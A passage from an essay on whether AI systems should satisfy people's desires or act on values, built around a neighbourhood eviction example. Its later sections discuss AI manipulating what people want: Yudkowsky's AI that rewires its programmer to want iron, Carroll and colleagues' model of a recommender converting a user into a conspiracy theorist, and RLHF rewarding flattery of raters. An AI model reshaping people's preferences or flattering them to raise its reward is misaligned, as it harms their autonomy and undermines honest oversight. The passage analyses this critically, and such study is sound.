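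The arithmetic also assumes that a neighbour's 2 and a family member's 4 are on the same scale. Choices between gambles can't establish this alone, so somebody has to decide how the scales line up. Doubling all the neighbours' numbers would leave every one of their choices the same, but their total would rise from 18 to 36, and the family would be evicted even at strength 5.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended the summing rule, suggested judging how strongly people want something by the risks they will take to get it. Somebody who risked his life to escape a despotic government that had barred him from university must want an education very badly. This seems sensible, but if a neighbour would risk prison to drive the family out, the same test would give his hatred extra weight. Harsanyi admitted that comparisons between people may rest on too little information.

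Sen and Williams argue in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), which includes this essay of Harsanyi's, that even perfect measurement would leave out something important. The summing rule reduces each person to a number and adds the numbers together, so the total doesn't show who wanted what, or why. They compare the people in such a calculation to the petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

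An example from Amartya Sen, retold by Chang, shows that changing the formula wouldn't help. In one society, the government takes money from a rich man and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Suppose each man has the same level of utility in both societies. Any rule based only on those levels must rank the two societies equal, even if it gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. To prefer redistribution to torture, a designer has to consider where the satisfaction came from.

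### Unanimous wishes and one book

A more cautious defender of desires could refuse to add up their strengths and instead act only on those that everybody shares. Economists call this the Pareto principle. Its weak form holds that if every person prefers A to B, then A is better for society. It doesn't require comparing how strong different people's desires are, and no majority can use it against a minority. But Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even this principle can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty.

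Sen thinks that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer yours to be white. His formal requirement is much weaker, since it only asks that two people each have one pair of outcomes where their own preference decides between the two.

In his example, Prude and Lewd have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Call the possible outcomes P (Prude reads it), L (Lewd reads it) and N (nobody does). Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives the two rankings:

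Lewd: P ≻ L ≻ N

Prude: N ≻ P ≻ L

Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. In G. A. Cohen's retelling, which Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, Prude thinks there is less danger that way. The paradox follows in three steps:

1. P and N differ only in whether Prude reads the book. That is his business and he prefers not to, so N ≻ P for society.
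2. L and N differ only in whether Lewd reads it. He prefers to, so L ≻ N.
3. Both men prefer P to L, so by the Pareto principle P ≻ L.

Society therefore ranks P above L, L above N, and N above P, so whichever outcome it chooses, it ranks another one higher. No rule for ranking outcomes can avoid this if it accepts whatever preferences people have, respects unanimous preferences and gives two people this much liberty.

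The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would still want to read the book and Prude would still want not to, but Prude would no longer mind Lewd reading it. Prude would then prefer L to P, so the unanimous preference in the third step would disappear and Lewd could read the book without conflict.

Chang keeps both principles by letting people give up their rights. If both men prefer P to L, Prude can agree to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't. This is a good reply where people can bargain, though Prude would be tempted to leave the book unopened once Lewd had given it up. But a system with both rankings could bring about P without asking either man, by taking the book from Lewd and making Prude read it. Both would prefer the result to L. A designer who insists on their agreement first cares about who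 decides, as well as which outcome people prefer.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson from such conflicts. They argue that any standard which gives weight to something besides people's utility will sometimes recommend an outcome that leaves everybody worse off. They conclude that anyone who cares about people should find notions of fairness troubling. Chang replies that a theory can put the Pareto principle first and use fairness only where people's preferences conflict. His proposal breaks some technical conditions that theorists often impose on such rankings, but it lets a designer accept the Pareto principle and still refuse to evict the family. Because the family wants to stay, the preference for eviction isn't unanimous, and the Pareto principle doesn't require it.

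### Leaving out hostile desires

The obvious fix is to stop counting the neighbours' hostility. Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends on her own wants, corrected for mistakes, but he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up wants across people. He argued, in the essay that Sen and Williams reprint, that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Colin can't oblige anybody to help him hurt the family out of malice. Colin still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his malice is excluded.

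If the neighbours act from pure malice, the repair works. Their 18 becomes 0, and adding more neighbours would not change the result. Discounting malice without excluding it would not be enough. At a tenth of its full weight, each neighbour's hostility would still count for 0.2, so 81 neighbours would outweigh the family by 16.2 to 16.

Sen and Williams object that Harsanyi has no formal test for which desires to exclude. A runner who wants to win wants her rivals to lose, but she isn't malicious. If Harsanyi excluded every preference directed against someone else's preferences, he would exclude many moral attitudes, including his own objection to envy. They conclude that he is relying on a simple moral view. Harsanyi could agree and say that he relied on it from the start, since anyone who proposes to satisfy other people's desires needs some reason to care about them. That seems right,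 but it means that the mere fact that Colin wants something no longer gives anybody a reason to help him. The reason is goodwill, and goodwill that extends to everyone and to new cases is a generalised value.

Excluding hostile desires is also hard to carry out. A utility scale comes from a person's choices between whole outcomes, and Sen and Williams doubt that it would stay consistent without the malice. If a neighbour dislikes the family and also wants their parking space, his choices show only the combined strength of the two motives. And if all nine neighbours wanted the parking space but bore the family no ill will, Harsanyi's rule would exclude nothing and the system would evict the family by 18 to 16. Fair treatment forbids that eviction too, so hostile desires are only part of what is wrong with the summing rule.

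The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about who else gets them. In his example, a white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. It would therefore exclude preferences based on affection for others as well as those based on malice.

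Dworkin's first argument was that counting external preferences is a kind of double counting, because what a person gets then depends partly on how much other people like him. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences could just as well be called undercounting. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, and reports that Dworkin later said he had meant the charge only as a summary.

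Dworkin's better argument concerns a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. Utilitarians hold that everybody's preferences count equally, so they can't be neutral about a theory that denies this. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's preference is therefore contradictory, since a utilitarian might think the theory false and still give weight to its supporters' satisfaction. The argument would also exclude too much, including the political preferences of people who accept a rival egalitarian theory, such as John Rawls's. Chang still favours excluding external preferences, because doing so fits the ideal of equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive. Dworkin openly relies on that ideal, which is also a generalised value.

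Harsanyi's and Dworkin's exclusions can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose half of each neighbour's desire is spite and half is the wish for a parking space, and half of each family member's desire is for his or her own sake and half is for the sake of the other three.

| What the system counts | For leaving | For staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every desire | 9 × 2 = 18 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Evict |
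| Everything except hostile desires (Harsanyi) | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Let them stay |
| Only personal desires (Dworkin) | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Evict |

The last row goes against the family because the system has ignored their concern for one another. Dworkin would have relied on a right to protect them, rather than on this revised sum. He defended rights that override the wishes of a majority, partly because a vote can't separate voters' personal motives from their external ones.

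Chang's version counts people's moral views when they shape how those people want to live, and excludes them when they concern how others should live. He points out that Dworkin's exclusion seems to cover the satisfaction environmentalists take in recycling, and a planner who ignored that satisfaction would have a reason to discourage their efforts. Chang would also count a person's moral objection to encountering pornography in public, provided it concerns the experience she wants for herself. Colin could try the same argument, saying that he has no views on how the family should live and only wants, for himself, the experience of a street without them. Chang recognises this difficulty in Dworkin's case, where any external preference can be redescribed as a personal one if a "good" can be anything at all. To exclude Colin's wish, a designer would need some view about which experiences a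 resident may claim when others would be worse off.

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "laundering" preferences with input filters, which keep certain desires out of the calculation. A right usually blocks certain results instead, regardless of the calculation. Goodin thought this was too little, because a government that counts people's contempt for someone has already shown him disrespect. He hoped to avoid bringing in values from outside, so he looked to a person's own preferences for reasons to exclude one of their desires.

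He can find one in Ruth's case. Suppose she is one of the nine and wishes her sense of fairness would override her desire to be rid of the family. The system can then ignore her 2 for eviction out of respect for what she herself wants. The total for eviction falls to 16, equal to the family's, so giving any weight to her wish to be fair lets them stay without bringing in a value she doesn't hold.

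Colin approves of his hostility, so this reason doesn't apply to him. Goodin also suggests that people could agree to give up their meddlesome desires if others did the same. Colin should accept if he might be the next target. But if he is securely popular, he has nothing to gain, and Goodin concedes that only people's moral principles can explain why they tolerate rules protecting a permanent minority. Goodin also has an ingenious argument about sadists, who enjoy humiliating people more than kicking dogs because people have greater dignity. A sadist's own desire therefore implies that public policy should recognise his victims' dignity. This argument doesn't apply to Colin either, because he would be happy never to think about the family again.

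That leaves Goodin with Harsanyi's argument that the sympathy which leads us to satisfy people's preferences can't require us to satisfy cruel ones. Laundering needs no outside value for people like Ruth, but for people like Colin it depends on the same goodwill as before.

### Counting desires for fairness

A defender of desires could instead keep every desire in the count and add the desire, which many people have, that others be treated fairly. If three people on the next street each want this for the family at strength 1, the total for staying rises from 16 to 19 and the family stays. Kaplow and Shavell would count such "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. The proposal uses only values that somebody already wants satisfied, and it doesn't require deciding whose desires are respectable.

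This proposal protects the family only while enough people care. Three bystanders who sided with Colin would raise the total for eviction to 21. A designer also can't combine it with Dworkin's proposal, which would exclude the bystanders' wishes because they are about how other people fare. The family's own desire for fairness may not make up the difference, because, as Sen and Williams point out, a fair deal can be important to a person even if he doesn't specifically desire it.

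The proposal also treats the bystanders oddly. A woman who says that evicting the family would be unfair doesn't think that her support strengthens their claim, or that the claim would lapse if she lost interest. She is judging what the city owes them, but the system records how strongly she feels. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought it rather eccentric for a utilitarian to use other people's judgements about social welfare as an ingredient in his own. Chang adds that the utilitarian becomes partly a pollster, who must help carry out popular moral views even when he considers them baseless. A defender might welcome this in a public system, because its designers have no special authority on what is fair. But the defender is then relying on a principle about who may decide for a city, and would presumably hold to it even if most residents didn't want it.

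Harsanyi offers a stronger reply by applying the sum to general rules instead of single acts. If everybody knew that people broke promises whenever doing so would satisfy slightly more desire, nobody could rely on a promise, even though each breach might do little damage. Similarly, if the city would evict any household that enough neighbours disliked, no household would be secure. People might stop repairing their homes or avoid taking an unpopular side in a dispute. Across a whole city, the desire for a secure home could easily outweigh the nine neighbours' 18. Harsanyi thought that such reasoning would support a network of rights, with only rare exceptions.

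This is probably the best way for a defender of desires to protect the family, since it needs neither a filter nor sympathetic bystanders. It works less well if everybody knows whom a rule will harm. In Williams's case, a rule that allowed the city to remove only the despised minority would not make anyone in the majority less secure. Harsanyi could exclude the majority's malice from the sum, but he would again be relying on goodwill. And if the majority felt no malice but wanted the minority's houses, he would have nothing to exclude.

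## When the system or the circumstances change what people want

The totals for the street have so far treated everyone's desires as fixed. But a system that talks to residents every day can change what they want, and telling it to satisfy as much desire as possible gives it a reason to. If it persuaded the nine neighbours to want the family to stay, each with a desire of strength 2, letting the family stay would score 18 + 16 = 34. If it instead wore the family down until all four wanted to leave, each with a desire of strength 4, evicting them would also score 34. Both results beat the 18 that the system can get without changing anyone's desires, and changing the desires of four people would probably be easier than changing those of nine.

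### The programmer who comes to want iron

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines a programmer who tries to build an AI on the principle "Do what I want". The AI ends up scoring outcomes like this:

| | 20 of X exists | 30 of Y exists |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | 60 |

The scores are consistent with multiplying the quantity of what the programmer wants by 1 for a weak desire and by 2 for a strong one. At first he weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain, so the AI scores 20 if it leaves his mind alone. Making Y would score nothing, because he doesn't want it. But if the AI first alters him so that he strongly wants Y, and then makes 30 of it, it scores 60. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. Yudkowsky says such an AI would destroy the world.

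By the end the programmer does want iron and has plenty of it, so this AI hasn't misread anybody. Yudkowsky objects that people don't think a future is good just because its inhabitants want what they have. If they did, they would ask to be changed into people who wanted something easy to get. One of his readers answered that some people do ask for this. They study ascetic philosophies to want less, and they might well take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change only their means and keep their deeper aims. That seems right about the pill, since anybody who takes it presumably wants to be healthy.

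Yudkowsky doesn't think a designer can solve this problem by patching the AI. If the designer caps the score or tells the AI to ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, the AI still gains by making him want something it can supply with near certainty. If the designer forbids it to modify the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to him would modify him. If the designer forbids particular methods, the AI has a motive to look for others, and a very intelligent AI would be good at finding them. In each case the AI still does better when the programmer's wants change, and the designer is only trying to block the ways it could change them.

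Yudkowsky's own remedy removes the AI's motive to change what the programmer wants. He compares an ordinary calculator, which computes 2 + 3 when someone enters it, with one that computes what it will itself display, so that any answer it displays is correct. An AI that aims at "whatever the programmer wants" and can change what he wants is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky thinks that people are like the ordinary one. When they ask what is right, they ask something like "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", with perhaps a thousand further clauses that nobody could write out. The AI would have to learn this question by studying people, but the question would stay the same if somebody later rewired them. In the example, the AI would go on scoring outcomes by the top row of the table, where 30 of Y is worth 0 however much the programmer has come to love iron.

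Yudkowsky allows that moral arguments can change people's ultimate values, and even their idea of what counts as a moral argument, as long as the changes grow out of the starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose summary of Yudkowsky's position had prompted the post, asked where each person's question comes from and whether it must be tied to a particular time. If a woman's values change, she may have meant something different by "should" before the change, or she may have been wrong at one of the two times. An AI would need to know which, because it would have to tell an argument that develops her starting point from one that replaces it. Holding a person's question constant also doesn't improve it. If Colin's question includes how to keep people he dislikes off his street, the AI will faithfully answer that.

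### Sour grapes

Desires can also change without manipulation by an AI or anyone else. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used "sour grapes" for preferences that change this way. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he thought the process was an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If satisfying desires is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

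Similarly, if years of hostility had reduced each family member's wish to stay from 4 to 1, the family's total would be 4, and three neighbours at strength 2 would be enough to evict them. The worse the neighbours had treated the family, the fewer hostile neighbours it would take.

Elster's account concerns how a preference arises, whether or not the person is badly off. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with deprivation. Sen wrote about people such as destitute labourers and wives under their husbands' control, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies and ask for little more. Their lives could look tolerable if judged by their satisfied desires. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them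 to see it differently.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would judge policy by a list of central capabilities, the things people should be able to do and be. The list doesn't depend on whether people currently want everything on it. Her village example also shows why a designer can't simply forbid all influence on desires, since the programme changed what the women wanted and few people would say this harmed them.

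Calling a preference adaptive can be disrespectful to the person who holds it, because it suggests that the observer knows her mind and she doesn't. *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical study of how ordinary people judge a case of domestic violence, describes the dispute among feminist theorists. Some hold that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational, lack autonomy or be acting against her own identity. Others hold that accepting it can be reasonable given her alternatives. If leaving would mean losing her children or risking her life, her staying shows only that she thinks the other options are worse.

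Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. He distinguishes the worthy ones from the rest by how the person who holds them appraises them. For example, a pianist who loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching has adapted her preferences, but she may be right to prefer teaching now. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few critics would give such preferences no weight.

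The charge of disrespect is strongest when somebody overrides what a person wants, and weaker when a city is deciding what to offer. The street's system could repair the family's drains on the same schedule as everyone else's without telling them they ought to care more about drains, and they could still turn the repair down. But this policy gives the family an equal claim to repairs whatever they have learned to ask for, so it isn't based on their desires.

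### Two machines

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making friends while you floated in a tank. Most people think that plugging in wouldn't be good for them. This is a problem for hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. Desire theories seem to avoid this problem, because people want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had.

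Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questioned whether desire theories escape the objection, and Lowe and Stenberg argued in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for desire theories too. One of their two objections closely resembles the familiar one against hedonism. Desire theories escape the familiar objection only in the case of people who want the real thing. Suppose a woman cares only about how her life feels from the inside. The machine gives her everything she wants, so a simple desire theory implies that her life in it is going very well. Somebody who thinks she is missing something can't explain what it is by pointing to a frustrated desire. A desire theorist may insist that she really is well off, since nobody else is entitled to decide what she should care about.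 But a hedonist could insist just as firmly that everybody else in the machine is well off.

*The Desire Machine* describes a device that makes the difficulty worse. It performs minor neurosurgery that makes you want everything that actually happens, instead of simulating a world to match your desires. You go back to your ordinary life and nothing frustrates you any more, but you also stop trying to change anything and come to want whatever injustices are going on. Since your desires are all satisfied in the real world, a desire theorist can't object that the satisfaction is an illusion.

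Whether a theory recommends this machine depends on which desires we use to judge a change of desire. If we use the earlier ones, almost every change looks like a mistake, because a person who stops wanting something becomes less likely to bring it about. By that standard, a child who wanted to be an astronaut should never have grown out of it. If we use the later ones, desires that are easier to satisfy are better to acquire. Someone who could come to want either a trip to Mars or an afternoon's woodworking should choose to want the woodworking. She would do better still to want what she already has, and best of all to want whatever happens.

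A desire theorist might answer that desires should change only in ways that fit with the rest of what the person wants. Surgery that replaced nearly all her desires at once would fail that test, but so would growing up, since an adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of those she had at five. Dreadful desires can also pass the test, as Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fit with his other wishes. And even if coherence gave a person reason not to enter the machine, the theory would still imply that someone who had spent her whole life in it was better off than the rest of us.

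*The Desire Machine* therefore proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when the thing desired is more worth wanting. What is worth wanting can differ between individuals, since dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner, but it doesn't depend simply on what the individual wants. The paper acknowledges that this gives up pure subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends only on her own attitudes.

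### A model in which wants can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into the mathematics that engineers use for reinforcement learning. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and it tries to maximise the total. The reward function stays the same throughout. Their extension, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function:

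R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the reward that a person in state θ assigns when action a turns situation s into s′. She can therefore assign different rewards to the same event depending on her state.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but after seeing some he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. Suppose the system scores each step by how Bob rates it at that step, and doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories then totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. So if the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best plan is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

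Another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, raises a problem for following a person's original wishes. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant pushes him into it, he will come to hate the life and value it at −10 per step. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one even after he hates it.

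Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves Bob alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one; makes Derek a miserable poet |
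| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people to improve beyond that; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her wants develop | Rules out influence, good or bad; in most of the examples the system does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait; makes the system less capable |
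| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice; can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the system could produce; none may find the result worse than inaction | Allows influence that they all accept; in Bob's case, only inaction |

They liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them.

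Making a system plan less far ahead does not always solve the problem. It would protect Bob, since converting him isn't worthwhile over the first two steps. But clickbait gets an immediate click and loses the site its readers' trust later, so a system has to plan further ahead to account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also consider a person who has only two possible reward functions and can't change back. They prove that if her average real-time reward after the change could exceed the best she could get without it, changing her is always optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead.

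Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a different case. Suppose that Bob dreads a course of reading lessons, at −100, and later loves to read, at +100. Most people would now want the system to influence him. The scores and the timing are the same as before, so no formula that uses only those can give the right answer in both cases. A designer also has to consider what kind of change it is. A desire theorist could look for this in further desires, such as a wish to become a reader, but Carroll and colleagues admit that their model has no direct way to represent wishes about one's own future preferences.

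These are toy examples with invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that the system knows every reward function and has some way of doing nothing. The paper reasonably says that the assumption of full knowledge strengthens its point, because better information about people's preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty.

Real people's answers are less orderly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and the patients differed in details such as dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to a repeated pair changed about 6–20% of the time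 on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers predicted those answers less accurately.

The researchers want an AI to follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but a record of choices doesn't show what caused a change. Their measure also includes people who answered the same pair differently in a single sitting, which looks more like inattention or a difficult choice than a change in moral views. Because the sessions spanned no more than two weeks and no AI was trying to influence anyone, the study provides little evidence about the larger changes that worried Carroll and colleagues.

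Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing, and that influence on preferences is both unavoidable and often fine. They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values:

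Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how far these layers recommend different actions at time t, γ lets the designer discount later conflicts, and ε is the most total conflict the designer will tolerate. This limit would stop a system from encouraging a desire that goes against the person's values. But Ruth already has such a conflict, and the system could reduce D by weakening her sense of fairness. Kanwal and Tran would rather bring lower-level goals into line with deeper commitments, but the formula doesn't require this, and one of the measures they suggest for D is explicitly symmetric. Colin would easily meet the limit because his hatred and his principles agree. Kanwal and Tran offer the formula as an untested sketch for others to develop.

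### What a designer could do about it

The simplest protection is to count only the desires that people hold when the system starts. The AI then gains nothing from the programmer's later love of iron. But a system built this way in 1800 would have treated support for slavery as settled and given no weight to anyone's later change of mind. One of Yudkowsky's readers used that date to warn another, who had dismissed the moral arguments of people reprogrammed to enjoy murder. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will become misaligned as society changes. Such systems would also preserve the effects of past deprivation, so the Indian villagers' lack of interest in clean water would count forever.

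Satisfying someone's earlier desires would not always be good for that person either. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood considers someone who will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him only pushpin, a children's game, from then on doesn't make him better off, even if he used to prefer it. The designer could update the desires every year, but if the system had already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the update would record a desire for more conspiracy theories.

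A designer could instead count people's desires not to be changed. Parfit used preferences about one's life as a whole to explain why the daily drug in his example does you no good, because you would rather not have that life, however many cravings it satisfied. In Yudkowsky's example, rewiring the programmer gains the AI 60 − 20 = 40 points, so his wish to be left alone would have to count for more than 40 to prevent this. The AI would also have to keep counting that wish after the rewiring, since otherwise it could remove the wish along with the others.

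This gives people some authority over their own minds, but they don't always use it well. Colin wants to go on hating the family. If his wish counts heavily enough, the system shouldn't tell him that they looked after his dog while he was in hospital. Someone who has never thought about being changed gets no protection. And people who ask for protection can change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Counting her original wish protects her from temptation but also denies her a say in what she eats now.

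Allowing only the changes that a person would endorse looks more flexible, but the result depends on when she is asked. Bob would reject his conversion beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and Derek would do the reverse. Kanwal and Tran have the person judge from her final state, so they need their other limits to stop the system from manufacturing her approval. If she has to approve beforehand, the rule blocks any moral improvement that she would at first resist, and a slaveholder might resist for a long time. Requiring approval both before and after is safer still, but blocks even more changes. Bruckner's test has a similar weakness, since someone whose hopes have shrunk may also have lowered the standards by which she judges them. Asking what she would endorse if fully informed doesn't help much because, as Heathwood points out, a fully informed person can also change what she wants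 for its own sake.

A ban on manipulation concerns how the system changes people, not which of their desires it should obey. It leaves Colin free to change his mind if somebody shows him that he is wrong, and it protects Bob even though he would later be grateful for the conspiracy theories. But manipulation is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues count any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system as influence, which covers good teachers as well as swindlers. A designer might forbid lies and any method that bypasses a person's judgement, but would still have to decide much else, such as which true facts the system mentions first and how often it repeats them. Yudkowsky's warning about loopholes also applies if the system still benefits from changing what people want.

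Most people don't want to be manipulated, so a desire theorist can support the ban. But the ban can't depend on whether each person currently wants it if it is to protect people who have never thought about manipulation and people who are glad afterwards that they were manipulated. It then works as a generalised value, a standard of honest dealing that covers everyone. Even that standard isn't enough for the family. The system could get them to ask for help with moving by telling them truthfully, every week, that nine of their neighbours want them gone and will probably never relent.

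## Whether values can be built out of corrected or impartial desires

Some of the nine neighbours may want the family gone only because they are mistaken about a fact. Someone who favours building on desires can tell the system to ignore those wants without appealing to fairness, since the neighbours would drop them if they knew the truth. This suggests a position between building on desires and building on values. The designer starts from what people want, corrects it for ignorance and confusion, perhaps also asks what each person would want from everybody else's position, and treats the result as people's values. If this works, fairness and honesty are what people want once they think clearly and look beyond themselves, and the designer doesn't have to choose between desires and values.

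### Correcting one desire

Petra, one of the nine, wants the family gone, and her desire has strength 2. Her tools disappeared from her shed in March, and she believes the family's elder son stole them. In fact, her brother borrowed them and forgot to mention it.

Suppose a woman wants the family next door to move away because she wrongly suspects them of stealing her tools. If she wants this only to protect her tools, she will stop wanting it as soon as she learns that the family didn't take them. But after months of suspicion, she may have come to dislike living next to them, whatever they do. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt was mainly interested in this second kind of desire. He called such desires intrinsic because they persist even when the person ignores everything the desired thing might lead to, and he thought that facts could gradually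 weaken them too.

In the method Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, according to Sennett in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Petra might picture the tools in her brother's garage whenever the boy walks past and she feels her dislike returning. She may use logic and facts from the science of the day or from publicly accessible evidence, according to Velleman (1988) in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. Brandt excludes all other influences, including evaluative language, rewards, the speaker's prestige and relaxation exercises, since any of these could bring in somebody's values. A friend may therefore remind Petra where the tools were but may not tell her to be ashamed of herself. If her dislike fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense, and any desire that survives the process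 is rational. He proposed to define "good" as what it is rational to desire.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses an imaginary adviser instead of a therapy. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's place, and he chooses clear fluids. We don't ask what he wants for himself now, because his needs differ from Lonnie's. Petra-Plus, for example, has no use for a message from her brother about the tools, but she would want Petra to get one. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because the adviser chose them. The same facts explain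 the adviser's choice.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith requires a fully rational self not only to have no false beliefs and every relevant true one, but also to try to make her desires more coherent and unified. Suppose a shop once accused Petra's daughter of stealing, and Petra wanted the manager to check before accusing anyone. Her rational self would notice that the same concern applies to the boy next door, and might come to want nobody to be punished on a guess. Of the three procedures, Smith's comes closest to producing a generalised value, because it can turn separate wants about particular people into one want about a class of cases.

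All three procedures keep a link to the person herself. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that this is attractive because the motivations that count are hers, however unlikely the circumstances in which she would have them. Correcting the neighbours' desires could also change the outcome on the street. If six of the nine neighbours share Petra's false belief and lose their hostility when they learn the truth, the total for eviction falls from 18 to 3 × 2 = 6, below the family's 16.

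### Extrapolating humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out this kind of correction for all of humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A but his *volition* is for box B. On harder questions, the AI would have to model people's minds and work out what they would want after four changes.

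| Change | What it might do on the street |
|---|---|
| They knew more | Petra learns where her tools went |
| They thought faster | A neighbour who wants quiet realises that thicker windows would serve him better than an eviction |
| They were more the people they wished they were | Ruth acts on her fairness, as she would prefer to, and not on her wish to be rid of the family |
| They had grown up farther together | The neighbours' views develop through years of dealing and arguing with other people |

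Yudkowsky illustrates the third change with a planned murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he made up this reason and is acting only out of hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. The AI doesn't need a rule against murder to reach this result, because killing Steve conflicts with the kind of person Fred wants to be.

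The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. He also wanted the AI to require much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. That would help the family, because four people strongly object to evicting them. But before he finished the essay, he decided that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting design, because it could make later improvements too difficult. He intended the whole scheme only as a first step, since the AI might find that humanity would want a completely different system.

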